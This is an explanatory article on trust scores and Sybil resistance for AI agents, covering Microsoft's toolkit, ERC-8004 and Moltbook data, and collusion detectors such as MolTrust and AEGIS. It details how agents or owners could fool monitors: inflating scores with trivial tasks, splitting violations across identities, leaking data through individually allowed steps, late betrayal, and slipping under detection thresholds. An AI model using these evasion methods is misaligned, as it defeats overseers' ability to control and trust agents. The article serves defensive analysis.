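The draft is stricter than Microsoft's toolkit about old scores. Every score must have a timestamp, and services must ignore scores without one. Hood recommends a maximum score age of 24 hours for reading data, five minutes for changing it and 30 seconds for making a purchase. A result that AgentMesh had saved for 15 minutes would be too old for a purchase.

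The draft doesn't specify how to compute the score. Hood compares the arrangement to credit ratings, where competing bureaus use their own secret formulas, and invites companies such as Experian and Equifax to rate agents. Hood gives some advice on method, including a warning against simple weighted averages, and argues that a poor result for identity or for evidence about the software should pull the whole score down even if everything else looks good. AgentMesh's formula is the kind of average Hood warns against, as the estimator's quick recovery shows.

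The comparison with credit ratings is imperfect because an owner can replace an agent's ID by registering a new agent. A credit bureau can track a borrower for decades because a person has one social security number and can't easily get another. Of Hood's two equivalents, an agent ID and an owner ID, only a well-verified owner ID would allow similar tracking.

### Do the scores predict misconduct?

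A threshold of 700 is useful only if agents above it misbehave less often than agents below it. This could be tested by scoring a large group of agents, watching what they do over the following months and comparing the two groups. Microsoft's specifications, tutorial and calibration guide report no such test, though the guide explains how to choose thresholds. Hood's draft has no results either, and lists a method for scoring past behaviour among its open items.

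The tests Microsoft describes check whether the software follows its own rules. The coordination specification, for example, requires tests that a score of 699 falls in the standard tier and 700 in the trusted tier. The package page for version 3.0.1 reports more than 1,669 passing tests but says the project's speed targets are "not yet benchmarked". *Microsoft Agent Governance Toolkit*, a summary of the project, says that no policy violations got through in reported benchmarks. That is evidence about the rules that block forbidden actions, not about the trust scores.

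The scores would probably fail to predict some kinds of misconduct. Microsoft's *Known Limitations & Design Boundaries* explains that the toolkit evaluates actions one at a time. An agent that is allowed to read the customer database and send messages can therefore copy the customer list into a public channel without breaking a rule. Both steps would count as compliant, so the agent's score could rise while it leaked the data. Microsoft says it is working on policies that apply to whole sequences of actions.

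The toolkit's log records what an agent attempted and whether the rules allowed it, but not whether the action achieved its purpose. A web service might report success but return outdated figures, and a developer who counted that as a completed task would raise the agent's score for a bad result. If the developer forgets to load rules, the toolkit allows every action by default, even though its dashboard may label the agent "governed".

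Endorsements are weak evidence too. AgentMesh doesn't yet require them to be signed, so a service can't verify who wrote one. Under the coordination specification, services should therefore treat endorsements as information, not proof, but they may still lower their threshold for an endorsed agent.

Missing data can also produce a misleading score. Under the identity specification, when AgentMesh can't find an agent's score, it uses 500, the same as for a new agent. That is too low to pass the default threshold of 700, but if the threshold were set to 500, an agent with a real score of 250 could pass when the lookup failed.

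## Can fake identities cheat a trust score?

A score can mislead even when the lookup works, because an attacker can supply the record behind it. An attacker with many identities has five main ways to do this:

| Attack | How it works | Score built from other agents' reports | Score built from a monitor's own observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual praise | the attacker's agents report good dealings with one another | exposed | resistant to false reports, but not to real, trivial work |
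| Slander | the attacker's agents report bad dealings with a rival | exposed | mostly resistant |
| Whitewashing | an agent drops a bad record and returns under a new name | exposed | exposed |
| Late betrayal | an agent behaves well until cheating is worth more than its record | exposed | exposed |
| Spreading misconduct | each agent breaks too few rules to cross a limit | exposed | exposed |

A single extra identity can be enough to raise a trust score through mutual praise. PageRank, the method behind Google's early ranking of web pages, treats a link as a recommendation. A page's score is the share of time that an imaginary reader spends on it by following links at random and occasionally jumping to a random page. *Manipulation-Resistant Reputations Using Hitting Time* (Hopcroft and Sheldon, 2008) describes how a page's owner can exploit this by setting up a second page and having each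 link only to the other. A reader who arrives at the first page and keeps following links goes to the second and straight back. If the reader follows a link 85% of the time, each arrival leads to an average of 1/(1 − 0.85²), or about 3.6, visits to the first page. The trick often raises a page's score by a factor of three to four, although nobody else has recommended it. Hopcroft and Sheldon's alternative counts only whether the reader reaches a page before jumping, so a page can't raise its own score by changing its links.

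A monitor that scores only what it observes can ignore recommendations. If the insurer's own software records whether the garages' estimator follows the rules, praise from forty other agents won't change the result. But an attacker's agents can give one another real work. If Microsoft's toolkit counts tasks no matter who assigned them, an owner could raise a new agent's score to 700 by having a second agent assign it 21 trivial tasks and accept the results.

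Attackers may gain more from slander than from praise. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) cites two studies of eBay. They suggest that negative comments lowered prices for at least some products, but they found no clear effect from positive ones. Some scoring methods limit the damage. In an experiment in *Flow-based reputation* (2012), the target of a slander campaign kept about 40% of its reputation even when there were as many fake accounts as real ones.

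A monitor that penalises agents for their partners' violations can also be vulnerable to slander. If the toolkit's 7.5-point penalty for a partner's violation applies no matter which agent initiated the interaction, an attacker could have four throwaway agents each hire the estimator and then break a rule. The estimator's score would fall from 725 to 695, below the threshold for full access, although the estimator had done nothing wrong.

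Late betrayal is harder to prevent. An agent might write 200 honest repair estimates and then divert a $50,000 payment. Until then its record is the same as an honest agent's, so any score based on past conduct will be the same too. The good record also gave the agent access to the payment.

An attacker who spreads misconduct across identities can keep each one's trust score above a threshold indefinitely. The estimator kept full access after its first attempt to send data to a forbidden address, so an owner with 100 such agents could break that rule 100 times. Each agent could then complete a few harmless tasks before trying again. A monitor would notice the pattern only if it added up violations across agents, and to do that reliably it would need to know which agents share an owner.

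### Why free identities make newcomers suspect

eBay let members change their names and carried their feedback over to the new name. But as Friedman and Resnick point out, a member with bad feedback could simply register again with a new email address. They used game theory to ask what this does to a community.

In their model, players from a large group meet in random pairs each round. If both players cooperate, each gets 1 point. If both cheat, neither gets anything. If only one cheats, the cheat gets 2 points and the other loses 1. A fixed share of players, α, leaves after each round, and the same number of newcomers arrives. Everyone can see the full history of every name, but can't tell a real newcomer from an old player with a new name.

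When players can't change names, they can deter cheating by refusing to cooperate with anyone who broke the rules in the previous round. This fails when new names are free, because a cheater can take the 2 points and return as a newcomer. The group could threaten to stop cooperating permanently if anyone cheats, but then one malicious player, or one honest player who pressed the wrong key, would end cooperation for everybody.

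A more robust solution is to put newcomers at a disadvantage. They always cooperate with established players, who cheat them with some probability *q*. This probability has to be high enough that a player would lose more by starting again under a new identity than it would gain by cheating.

Suppose a tenth of the players leave each round. A player who cheats a cooperative partner gains 1 extra point immediately. In the next round, an established player expects 1 + 0.1*q* points, because one partner in ten is a newcomer who can be cheated for an extra point. A newcomer expects only 1 − 1.8*q*, because nine partners in ten are established players, and being cheated means losing 1 point instead of gaining 1. The difference is 1.9*q*, and the cheat has a 90% chance of staying long enough to suffer it. Cheating therefore doesn't pay if

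0.9 × 1.9*q* ≥ 1,

which requires *q* to be at least about 0.585.

Established players must therefore cheat more than half of the newcomers they meet, nearly all of whom are honest. A newcomer's first round is worth slightly less than nothing on average. Because each of these meetings produces 1 point in total instead of 2, the average payoff across all players falls from 1 to

1 − α/(2 − α),

or about 0.947 in this example. Friedman and Resnick prove that no stable arrangement can do noticeably better in a large group whose members occasionally make mistakes. Any rule that deters cheats must make newcomers worse off than established players, since a returning cheat looks exactly like a newcomer.

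Although the loss is only about 5%, it falls on the people a community may most want to attract. Friedman and Resnick describe an online support group for parents of premature babies where someone claiming to be a 15-year-old girl ran a scam for months. Members then agreed to give a coordinator information to verify that they were parents, and the suspicion put off some newcomers.

Microsoft's toolkit imposes milder dues by giving new agents only low-risk work until their scores rise. In Friedman and Resnick's model, this slow start is less efficient than letting established players exploit newcomers, because nobody gains what the newcomers lose. But every interaction in the model has the same stakes. In practice, low-risk work limits the harm a malicious newcomer can do, which is a good reason to prefer a slow start.

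The model also leaves out two possibilities that matter for agents. Its players can't plan a final betrayal because they don't know when they will leave. They also use only one name at a time, whereas the owner of a fleet of agents can pay dues on several names at once.

### What is a new name worth?

Suppose a score starts newcomers at 500, gives full access at 700 and can rise by at most 50 points a day. An agent that has fallen to 250 needs nine days of good behaviour to reach 700 under its old name. If registration is open, it can return under a new name at 500 and reach 700 in four days. It also immediately regains whatever access the system allows at 500. The gain would be larger in Microsoft's toolkit, where an agent below 300 loses its credentials by default.

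An operator can reduce this gain in several ways, but most of them cost honest newcomers something:

| Rule | What the agent at 250 gains from a new name | What an honest newcomer faces |
|---|---|---|
| start at 500 | five days | four days' wait |
| start at 250 | nothing | nine days' wait |
| start at 100 | it loses three days | 12 days' wait |
| start at 500, with an entry fee | five days, minus the fee | four days' wait and the fee |
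| start at the owner's existing score | nothing | four days' wait and proof of ownership |

If newcomers started at 250, an agent whose score had fallen to 100 would still gain by rejoining under a new identity. To remove that gain for every agent, the operator would have to start newcomers at the lowest score an agent can fall to.

The right entry fee depends on how much access is worth to the agent's owner. If full access earns $100 a day, the five days saved are worth $500, so a fee above $500 would make the new name unprofitable. A hobbyist whose agent earns $2 a day would need more than 250 days to earn that fee back. A company whose agent earns $10,000 a day would readily pay it, because five days are worth $50,000.

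Friedman and Resnick show the same problem with an example in which money matters a hundred times more to poor players than to rich ones. Cheating gains a player 1 point, so a fee deters rich players only if it costs them more than 1 point. The same fee costs a poor player more than 100 points, although a player who stays for the average ten rounds can expect to earn only about 10. They also considered sharing the fees among participants, but players who expected to leave early would not get their money back. A deposit that owners forfeit for misconduct avoids permanently charging honest owners, but it needs a central authority to decide what counts as misconduct.

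A waiting period does little to stop an attacker who prepares replacements in advance. To betray someone every day, an attacker needs about four agents building up their records at any time if new agents start with a score of 500, and about 12 if they start with 100. Running the eight extra agents is a small expense for most attackers, but the lower starting score makes every honest newcomer wait eight more days. An entry fee works better because the attacker has to pay it for each replacement.

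Linking the record to the owner removes the advantage of a new name without making every newcomer wait longer. Friedman and Resnick propose "once-in-a-lifetime" identifiers, which an intermediary issues to each person only once per community. They compare the cryptography to a sealed envelope lined with carbon paper. The intermediary checks who sent the envelope and signs the outside, which copies the signature onto a letter inside containing the person's chosen identifier. The intermediary therefore knows that the person has an identifier, but not which one. Members can trust newcomers who have such an identifier and refuse to cooperate with anyone who doesn't, so the dues become unnecessary.

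*Reputation Systems for Anonymous Networks*, by Androulaki, Choi and colleagues, describes a similar scheme that uses electronic cash as reputation points. Honest users can change pseudonyms and keep a good reputation, but it is hard for dishonest users to escape a bad one.

These schemes require honest newcomers to prove their identity to someone. Linking records to owners can also be unfair to a company with a thousand agents. If one is hijacked and the company's score drops to 250, its next agent also starts at 250, even if it runs on different software and has nothing to do with the incident.

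### Copying a whole network of praise

A trust score that relies on agents' reports about one another cannot rule out gains from fake identities if it treats all participants alike, as Cheng and Friedman proved in *Sybilproof Reputation Mechanisms* (2005). Loiseau's lecture slides, *Network Economics* (2016), cover the main definitions and results.

A reputation function takes a network of reports and gives each participant a score. It is symmetric if scores depend only on who praised whom, so renaming the participants doesn't change them. It is rank-Sybil-proof if nobody can use extra identities to catch up with a participant that used to rank higher. A separate property, value-Sybil-proofness, means that none of an attacker's identities can score higher than the attacker's original identity did before the attack.

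Suppose agents A and C both praise B, and nobody praises the attacker's agent, M. B therefore ranks above M. The attacker registers three more agents, A′, B′ and C′, and has them copy the reports:

```
Before:   A → B ← C     M
After:    A → B ← C     M     A′ → B′ ← C′
```

Swapping each original agent with its copy leaves the network unchanged, so a symmetric function must give B′ the same score as B. The attacker then has an agent that ranks level with B, although no honest agent has praised it. If praise raises scores, one more fake agent praising B′ would put it ahead of B.

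The argument applies to any symmetric function that ranks some participant above the attacker. If M has dealings with the others, the attacker gives the copies matching dealings with M. The argument does not apply to a function that always gives everyone the same score, but such a function is useless. Copying a network of 10,000 agents takes about 10,000 fakes, which is not a major obstacle when agents are software. Attackers may need far fewer. Loiseau also gives a stronger theorem that no symmetric function is rank-Sybil-proof, even if an attacker can add only one identity.

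The solution is to treat some participants differently. If a buyer already trusts A, it can count only recommendations that trace back to A. B then benefits from A's recommendation but B′ doesn't, because no arrow runs from A to any of the copies. Loiseau lists one function of this kind that is Sybil-proof in both senses. However, the buyer must first find a participant it can trust, which is difficult.

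The theorem does not apply directly to a monitor's score, which can depend on information that an attacker can't write for itself. To get the same score as the estimator, an agent has to reproduce the estimator's observed behaviour, which may take months of real work or a few minutes of trivial tasks.

Hopcroft and Sheldon call the definition of Sybil-proofness very strong, because a function fails if an attacker can improve their rank at all, however much effort this takes. A system could therefore fail even if cheating took too much effort to be worthwhile. Stannat, Ileri and colleagues (2021), in *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems*, argue that the definition is too weak, because it considers the attacker's identities one at a time. Forty fakes that each score a little less than the attacker's original identity don't violate it, but together they may obtain far more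 work or money than the original could alone. They therefore compare the total gain of all the attacker's identities with what the attacker has contributed.

### A separate score for each skill

An agent can also earn a good record at something easy and use it to get other kinds of work. A single score encourages this because an agent that earns trust by taking notes is trusted equally to make payments. A separate score for each skill should be more accurate, but an agent may have very little history in any one skill. *When Should Agent Trust Be Conditional?* (Xia and Wang, 2026) examines when separate scores help and how an attacker could exploit them.

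They filled gaps in an agent's record by borrowing evidence from related skills. With two skills, phone tasks and note-taking, an agent's score for phone tasks is

(*n* × *s* + β × *m* × *r*) / (*n* + β × *m*),

where *n* is the number of phone tasks it has attempted, *s* its average result on them, *m* the number of note-taking tasks and *r* its average result on those. The weight β determines how much a note-taking task counts towards the phone score. If β is 0, the scores are completely separate, and if it is 1, the formula produces a single score.

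Xia and Wang first simulated 12 agents with four skills. They measured how far the agents chosen by each method fell short of the best agent for each skill, on a scale from 0 to 1. When the agents differed greatly and had attempted only one task per skill, borrowing between skills reduced the shortfall to 0.107, compared with 0.176 for completely separate scores. The advantage disappeared as evidence accumulated, because separate scores became accurate on their own. When agents were similar, a single score was good enough. Borrowing between unrelated skills made the choices slightly worse.

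They then used published results for 14 agents on 168 tasks from AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents use simulated phone apps and a program checks the outcome. Always choosing the best agent overall gave a success rate of 48.8%, while choosing the best agent for each app gave 54.2%. On a harder set of 380 tasks, choosing by app raised the average score by only 0.01.

Even the larger gain is probably an overestimate, because the same results were used to choose the agents and to grade the choices. With this method, choosing agents by app can't score worse than choosing them overall. The agents also ran on models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3, which are far behind current ones. Xia and Wang expect larger gains in marketplaces with more specialised agents and less evidence about each.

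The attack exploits borrowing. Suppose an honest agent has attempted 24 phone tasks with an average result of 0.8 and 24 note-taking tasks with an average of 0.9. With β at 0.1, its phone score is about 0.81. An attacker's agent has completed one note-taking task perfectly and never attempted a phone task. Its phone score is

(0 + 0.1 × 1 × 1) / (0 + 0.1 × 1) = 1,

so it gets the next phone task. On the AppWorld data, an attacker with no ability at phone tasks won them all in this way, and the shortfall rose from 0 to 0.94. It also worked when the attacker divided 24 note-taking tasks among up to six identities.

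No agent had to lie, because a program had verified every result. Limiting the number of note-taking tasks an agent could count didn't help, since one was enough. Lowering β didn't help either, because β cancels out of the attacker's score. Xia and Wang also tried borrowing only between skills that the data showed to be related, but this failed because note-taking and phone ability were closely correlated among the honest agents.

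One defence reduced the shortfall to 0 again by borrowing nothing for an agent that had never attempted the skill. An attacker could get around this rule by deliberately failing one phone task, but it then needed 64 perfect note-taking tasks to win phone work. After two or more failures, 64 were not enough. Xia and Wang don't claim that the rule makes the system resistant to Sybil attacks.

The rule may be easier to evade than those figures suggest. Under the same formula, an agent that passes one easy phone task and one note-taking task has a perfect phone score, because one success out of one scores the same as a thousand out of a thousand.

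A simple remedy, which Xia and Wang did not test, would be to add five imaginary failures to every agent's record. The honest agent's phone score would fall to 0.68 and the attacker's to 0.02, and the attacker would need more than 100 perfect note-taking tasks to catch up. But this is another way of distrusting newcomers, because an honest new agent that had completed its first three phone tasks perfectly would score only 0.38.

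## What have measurements of open agent networks found?

The best field data on fake identities among AI agents come from ERC-8004, a registry on public blockchains, and Moltbook, a social network for agents, both of which anyone could join. The number of agents on either network is a very poor guide to the number of independent participants. It is much harder to tell from the data how many of those agents belonged to attackers.

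### How ERC-8004 works

A blockchain is a public ledger that many computers maintain together. People use it through wallets, which are based on key pairs, so one person can create thousands of them. People normally pay a small fee from their wallet for each entry they add. The ledger can also hold programs, called smart contracts, that anyone can use.

*ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) is a draft standard for three such contracts, intended to let agents from different organisations find and assess one another without existing trust. The identity registry gives each agent a number and records which wallet owns the agent. The owner can add a link to a file that describes the agent and lists its services. The reputation registry stores reviews, each with a number, up to two labels such as "quality" or "uptime", and an optional link to evidence. The validation registry is for independent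 checks, such as repeating an agent's work.

If the garages register their estimator, any wallet can review it, even one whose owner has never asked for an estimate. A buyer who wants a score chooses which reviewers to count, and the contract averages their ratings. The contract rejects reviews from the estimator's registered owner or operator, but the garages can get around this by reviewing it from a new wallet.

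Earlier drafts required an agent to authorise each reviewer. One, published by Ethereum, also limited scores to between 0 and 100. According to that draft, Sybil attacks were still possible, since attackers could authorise their own fake reviewers. The requirement did make it harder for strangers to slander an agent, but it is no longer in the contracts now in use. The standard's designers expect other services to work out which reviewers to trust.

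### Mostly empty registrations

For *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (June 2026, revised October), Xiong, Li and colleagues collected registrations and reviews from three blockchains: Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain (BSC) and Base, a cheaper network built on top of Ethereum. The data cover 173,473 agents and run from the registry's launch in early 2026 to 13 May.

| | Ethereum | BSC | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
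| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file that lists a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Agents with reviews | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
| Reviews | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Wallets that wrote reviews | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Median cost of moving a score across 90 | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |
| Reviewers flagged as Sybils | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Reviewed agents with no reviews left without the flagged ones | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

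The study's count includes any service named in a valid file, so fewer may work than its abstract implies by calling them "live". ASPERN, a commercial dashboard, reported in October that only 683 of the 2,579 agent hosts it contacted had answered, though some of the hosts it contacted may not have been in ERC-8004.

An empty registration isn't necessarily part of an attack, because people also reserve names for later use and platforms register agents in bulk for their customers. An account associated with one platform, Nookplot, registered 6,975 agents on Base and transferred 6,909 of them to different wallets. The ledger would look the same whether those wallets belonged to 6,909 customers or to one person.

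Counting owners is not much better than counting agents, because each "owner" is a wallet and one person can hold many wallets. ASPERN's October figures show 941,317 registrations and 703,467 distinct owners, or about 1.3 agents per owner, but this ratio doesn't measure how widely ownership is spread among people.

OB-David's separate analysis of Ethereum, *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?*, found that about 95% of agents had no reviewers by 9 June, which agrees with Xiong and colleagues' count. A commenter on the analysis pointed out that agents may do much of their work without recording it on the blockchain, so an agent with no reviews may still be active.

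### What it costs to change a score

The contract accepts values up to 10^38, positive or negative, and averages them without checking what they measure. Some reviewers score agents out of 5 and others out of 100, sometimes under the same label. Some use the field to record an agent's revenue in dollars.

An attacker can therefore move an average to any realistic target with a single review. If an agent has *n* reviews with an average of *m*, the value needed to reach a target τ is

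(*n* + 1)τ − *nm*.

For an agent with nine reviews averaging 60, one review of 360 raises the average to 90. The most-reviewed agent in the data had 1,552 reviews averaging 99.9, and a single review of about −155,000 would have reduced its score to zero.

A buyer could ignore values outside the range 0 to 100. The attacker would then need 27 perfect reviews to raise the first agent from 60 to 90, which would cost about seven cents on Base.

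The potential gains are also small so far. Among agents on Base with payments that Xiong and colleagues could trace, the median had received $0.70 in total, though that is 259 times the cost of manipulating its score. The study didn't examine whether anyone had lost money because of a false score.

### How the study flagged reviewers

A new wallet usually needs some of the blockchain's own currency to pay fees. Xiong and colleagues grouped reviewers whose first funds came from the same wallet. They also traced funding through intermediate wallets, so if A funded B and B funded C, both B and C belonged to A's group. If one wallet had funded reviewers on two blockchains, they put those reviewers in the same group.

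They ignored first funders that were smart contracts, because these are often shared infrastructure. They flagged the remaining reviewers that shared a source of funds, without requiring evidence of suspicious behaviour.

Only afterwards did they examine how the groups behaved. They measured how often reviewers returned to the same agents and how often they reused the same scores and labels. Some of the groups are hard to explain as collections of independent customers:

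- On Ethereum, nine wallets with one funder wrote 90 reviews of just three agents, and 89% of the scores were 100.
- On BSC, 20 wallets with one funder wrote 21,863 reviews, about three quarters of that blockchain's total.
- On Base, one operator funded 80 wallets through a smart contract. Each gave a score of 100 to ten agents, and 79 of the wallets then made no further transactions.

The method can also miss coordinated reviewers. The shared-funder rule would not have flagged the 80 wallets in the Base group, because a smart contract funded them.

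### Could honest reviewers look the same?

Someone new to a blockchain often buys currency on an exchange and withdraws it to a new wallet. Exchanges commonly send withdrawals from ordinary wallets. Excluding smart contracts doesn't remove these wallets, and Xiong and colleagues describe no step that does. Two strangers could therefore end up in the same group because they used the same exchange, or the same platform that gives new users a little currency for fees.

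Honest reviewers are more likely to share a funding wallet by chance as the number of reviewers grows. Suppose every reviewer is honest and receives their first funds from one of 500 wallets, chosen at random. The rule would flag about 14% of reviewers in a group of 76 (the number on BSC), 71% in a group of 618 (Ethereum) and nearly all in a group of 3,073 (Base). The study's percentages rise in the same order. Coordinated reviewers could also produce that pattern, so shared funding alone isn't enough to tell whether reviewers are coordinated.

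A better test would remove known exchange wallets and then apply the rule to random wallets that had never written a review. If the rule flagged 70% of 618 such wallets, the 73.5% it flagged on Ethereum would mean very little.

The payment data are another reason for caution. On Base, 770 reviews cite a payment, and 713 of them come from flagged reviewers. Xiong and colleagues conclude that citing a payment is not evidence that a review is genuine, because nobody checks the claim. But they also matched 669 payment references to real transactions, so at least 612 of the reviews from flagged reviewers cite a real payment. Some reviewers may have copied the references or paid their own agents. Others could be real customers who shared a source of funds, since 668 of the payments went through a single marketplace.

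Other evidence against the reviews doesn't depend on who funded the wallets. On Base, 11,800 of the reviewed agents, or 41%, had no link to a registration file when the study ended, so customers couldn't find a way to contact them through the registry. One wallet had reviewed the same agent 1,181 times. 93.8% of reviewers on Base had never made a payment of the kind used by x402, a common payment system for agents. Some may have used free services or paid another way, but most reviews on Base very likely aren't opinions from paying customers. It is much less certain how many came from Sybil attackers.

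*A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum* (Liu, 2026) examined the first 10,000 agents registered there and found that a single wallet had written 645 of their 980 reviews. Nearly all of that wallet's reviews carried labels for trust or for whether an agent was online, which suggests an automated monitoring service. A service that uses one wallet isn't posing as many participants, so this isn't a Sybil attack. Liu did not judge whether any reviewer was malicious.

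The effect of the flagged reviews also varied by chain. Among Ethereum agents that listed a service and had both flagged and unflagged reviews, the flagged reviews raised scores by a median of 15.9 points, as one would expect from fake praise. On BSC, flagged reviews lowered the scores of agents with both kinds by a median of about nine points. The largest group there usually gave a score of 70, which is surprising if the aim was to promote an agent.

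The percentages of agents left with no reviews depend on the same flags. Agents have only a few reviews each on average, so wrongly flagging a reviewer can easily erase an agent's whole record. The results in the study's main text (15.5%, 72.3% and 89.4%) also differ slightly from the abstract's figures in the table above.

### What the researchers recommend

Xiong and colleagues propose six changes to the standard:

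| Problem | Proposed change |
|---|---|
| Empty registrations look like working agents | define one test for a working agent and hide those that fail |
| Review values measure different things | give each label a fixed unit and range |
| One review can move the average | use a median or trimmed mean and limit each reviewer's influence |
| Reviewers need not be customers | link each review to a verified payment or task |
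| Reviews cost almost nothing | make influence more expensive as the stakes rise, for example with a deposit |
| One owner can use many wallets | limit the influence of each funder or verified identity |

They did not build or test these changes. Limiting influence by funder would bring back the exchange problem, because thousands of honest customers might have to share one reviewer's influence. An attacker could avoid the limit by funding each fake from a different source. Limiting influence by verified identity would be fairer, but someone would have to verify the identities.

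Some services calculate their own scores from the registry's data. Quicknode's *Reputation formula (v1.3)* gives "Sybil resistance" a weight of 20%, which rises to about 24% on blockchains with no validation registry. On those blockchains, an agent that got zero for Sybil resistance and full marks for everything else would score about 76 out of 100.

Xiong and colleagues shared their findings with the standard's proposers and used the response to revise their paper. In the October version, they still recommend the six changes for a future revision of ERC-8004.

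According to 林 (2026), in *Pocket Network Foundation 聯手推 ERC-8294，強化以太坊去中心化 AI 代理驗證*, a proposed addition to the standard, the draft ERC-8294, would let a buyer require checks by a minimum number of independent operators. It would leave the existing validation contract unchanged. Counting operators is better than counting wallets, but the draft doesn't prescribe how a network should select them, so the protection would depend on how well each network established that its operators were independent.

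Two more drafts followed in October. EconoTimes' *Ethereum Repository Adds Two Draft Proposals for AI Agent Standards* reports that one covers group decisions and the other covers links from agents' directory entries to skills, tasks and identities on the blockchain.

### Many agents per owner on Moltbook

Moltbook, unlike ERC-8004, kept a list of the people who owned its agents. The security company Wiz found that list in a misconfigured database in January 2026. Its *Hacking Moltbook* reports 1.5 million agents and about 17,000 human owners, an average of 88 agents each. Moltbook did not limit how quickly people could register agents, so a simple program could have added millions.

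The site also had no way to verify whether an "agent" was an AI system or a person using a script. Fortune (2026) quoted Wiz's conclusion that the network was "largely humans operating fleets of bots".

The average may be far from typical. If one person had registered a million agents, the other owners would have had only about 29 each. The 17,000 owners are accounts, so some people may have had more than one.

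Owning 88 agents is an attack only if they pose as independent participants, for example by all voting for the same post. An owner might instead run a separate agent for each hobby, or start dozens as an experiment. Wiz counted owners but didn't report whether their agents voted together. It described the ratio of agents to owners as a likely sign of how new such networks are, "rather than a flaw".

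Even an analysis of the votes might not answer the question, because the database had let outsiders edit posts, and Wiz warned that this cast doubt on votes and reputation points from the same period. Moltbook could still have limited the influence of large fleets by counting one vote per owner, since it already had the list of owners.

### What this means for controlled registration

Both networks let strangers register large numbers of agents. A company that approves each registration on its SPIRE server should have far fewer empty entries than ERC-8004, so the open networks' high percentages are a poor guide to how common fake agents are in such a company.

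The problems with reviews are more likely to also occur in networks that use SPIFFE, because a valid SVID can show which agent wrote a review but not whether the agent was a real customer.

None of these studies measured a SPIFFE-based deployment. A comparable study would need to record who owned each SPIFFE ID, who approved it, and how the agents voted or reviewed one another. Outsiders can't download this information as they can from a blockchain, because registration entries and logs are normally private.

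Unlike Xiong and colleagues, an organisation that studied its own agents could check suspected groups against its records of who owns each agent, and so measure how often a detection method wrongly linked agents with different owners. But the results might not apply to agents from other organisations.

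## Can fake identities be recognised by how they behave together?

Agents with the same owner may support one another unusually often or act at the same moments, even if each agent's own record looks ordinary. Suppose three agents each praise the garages' estimator once. No single report is suspicious, but it would be odd if the three had also praised the same ten other companies and nobody else. A monitor can look for such patterns by scoring pairs and groups as well as single agents. Researchers did this with payment records when they grouped ERC-8004 reviewers by their source of funds. Monitors on other networks can use votes, endorsements or activity logs.

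### How often one agent backs another

In *Fortytwo*, Larin, Naumenko and colleagues (2025) propose a network in which AI models run by strangers all answer the same question and then judge one another's answers. Each participant, or node, compares pairs of the other nodes' answers, and the network combines the comparisons into a ranking. An attacker with several nodes could submit poor answers that take little computation and have its nodes rank each other's answers highly.

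To detect this, the network calculates how often node *i* supports node *j*:

*c* = rounds in which *i* ranked *j* in the top half / rounds in which both took part.

If *N* nodes ranked answers at random, *c* would average *N*/(2(*N* − 1)), because the top half has *N*/2 places and each node ranks only the *N* − 1 others. The network becomes suspicious when *c* exceeds a threshold τ, typically 1.2 times this chance rate. It then multiplies the weight it gives the pair by

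exp(−λ × (*c* − τ)),

where λ is typically between 10 and 20.

With 11 nodes, the chance rate is 0.55 and the threshold is 0.66. If one node always ranks another in the top half, *c* is 1, and a λ of 10 leaves exp(−3.4), or about 3%, of the original weight. Support in 75% of rounds leaves 41% of the weight, and support in 65% of rounds carries no penalty.

Honest nodes can cross the threshold by luck. If all answers are equally good, each pairing has about a 13% chance of doing so after 20 rounds and about a 1% chance after 100. Eleven nodes form 110 pairings, counting each direction separately, so even after 100 rounds there would be about one false alarm on average.

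A more serious problem is that good nodes lose weight too, because they deserve more support than chance would give them. If every honest judge puts a node's answers in the top half 80% of the time, each judge's pairing with that node keeps only about 25% of its weight. It would be fairer to compare one node's opinion of another with everyone else's. This would flag a node that its partner always ranks in the top half but others rank there only a fifth of the time, without flagging a node that everyone rates highly. Larin and colleagues don't describe such a correction.

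Larin and colleagues say their simulations show that running more than one colluding node is never profitable if λ is above 10 and the tests for joining cost far more than taking part. They give no figures from the simulations. Their formula for the attacker's income also omits the threshold, which makes the penalty much harsher than under the rule they propose. With that formula, even a pair at the chance rate of 0.55 would lose 99.6% of its weight. The simulated nodes could coordinate perfectly, but Larin and colleagues describe no attacker that adapted by keeping its support just below the threshold.

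### Who endorses whom

MolTrust, a registry that scores agents from 0 to 100, checks for agents with nearly the same endorsers. It measures the overlap with the Jaccard coefficient, which is the number of endorsers that two agents share divided by the number that endorsed at least one of them (Kroehl, 2026, *From Specification to Deployment*, later retitled *Trust Without Trusting*). If A, B, C and D endorsed one agent and A, B, C and E endorsed another, the two agents share three of five endorsers, so the coefficient is 0.6.

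MolTrust deducts points only if the coefficient exceeds 0.8. The deduction is

coefficient × number of endorsers × 0.5 × 20.

Two agents with the same four endorsers have a coefficient of 1, so each loses 40 points.

It is easy to avoid exceeding this threshold. Two agents with nine endorsers each can do so if just one endorser on each list differs. The test can also miss a simple ring of fakes. If five fakes all endorse one another but can't endorse themselves, each has four endorsers, and any two share three of the five endorsers on their combined lists. Their coefficient is 0.6, so none of them loses any points. In a ring of *k* fakes, the coefficient is (*k* − 2)/*k*, which doesn't exceed 0.8 until the ring has 11 members.

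A second rule makes such a ring harder to build. An agent's score falls to zero unless its endorsements come from at least three fields, such as shopping, travel and sports. The attacker therefore has to build credible activity in several fields. But an honest agent that only books train tickets and has endorsements only from the travel field also scores zero.

MolTrust also requires both parties to sign the record of an interaction. Kroehl argues that a forger would have to compromise two separate keys, but someone who owns both agents already has both.

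As of April 2026, MolTrust had 54 agents and 57 endorsements. Kroehl had neither observed nor simulated an attack on it, so there is no evidence of how well the rules work or how attackers would adapt. Kroehl plans to compare other thresholds once MolTrust has more than 200 agents.

### Comparing activity across sessions

In *Attestation is All You Need*, Li, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested a monitor called AEGIS that watches AI agents on a shared research computer. The attackers in the test hijacked agents that had valid credentials and divided work among them. This isn't a Sybil attack, but a Sybil attacker could divide work among its agents in the same way.

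In one of the four attacks, an agent copied sensitive data into a shared location. A second agent read the data and sent it out through its normal encrypted connection to a language model. Each agent's actions looked plausible on their own. AEGIS compares the agents' file activity and raises an alert if one agent writes to a location and another reads from it within a set time.

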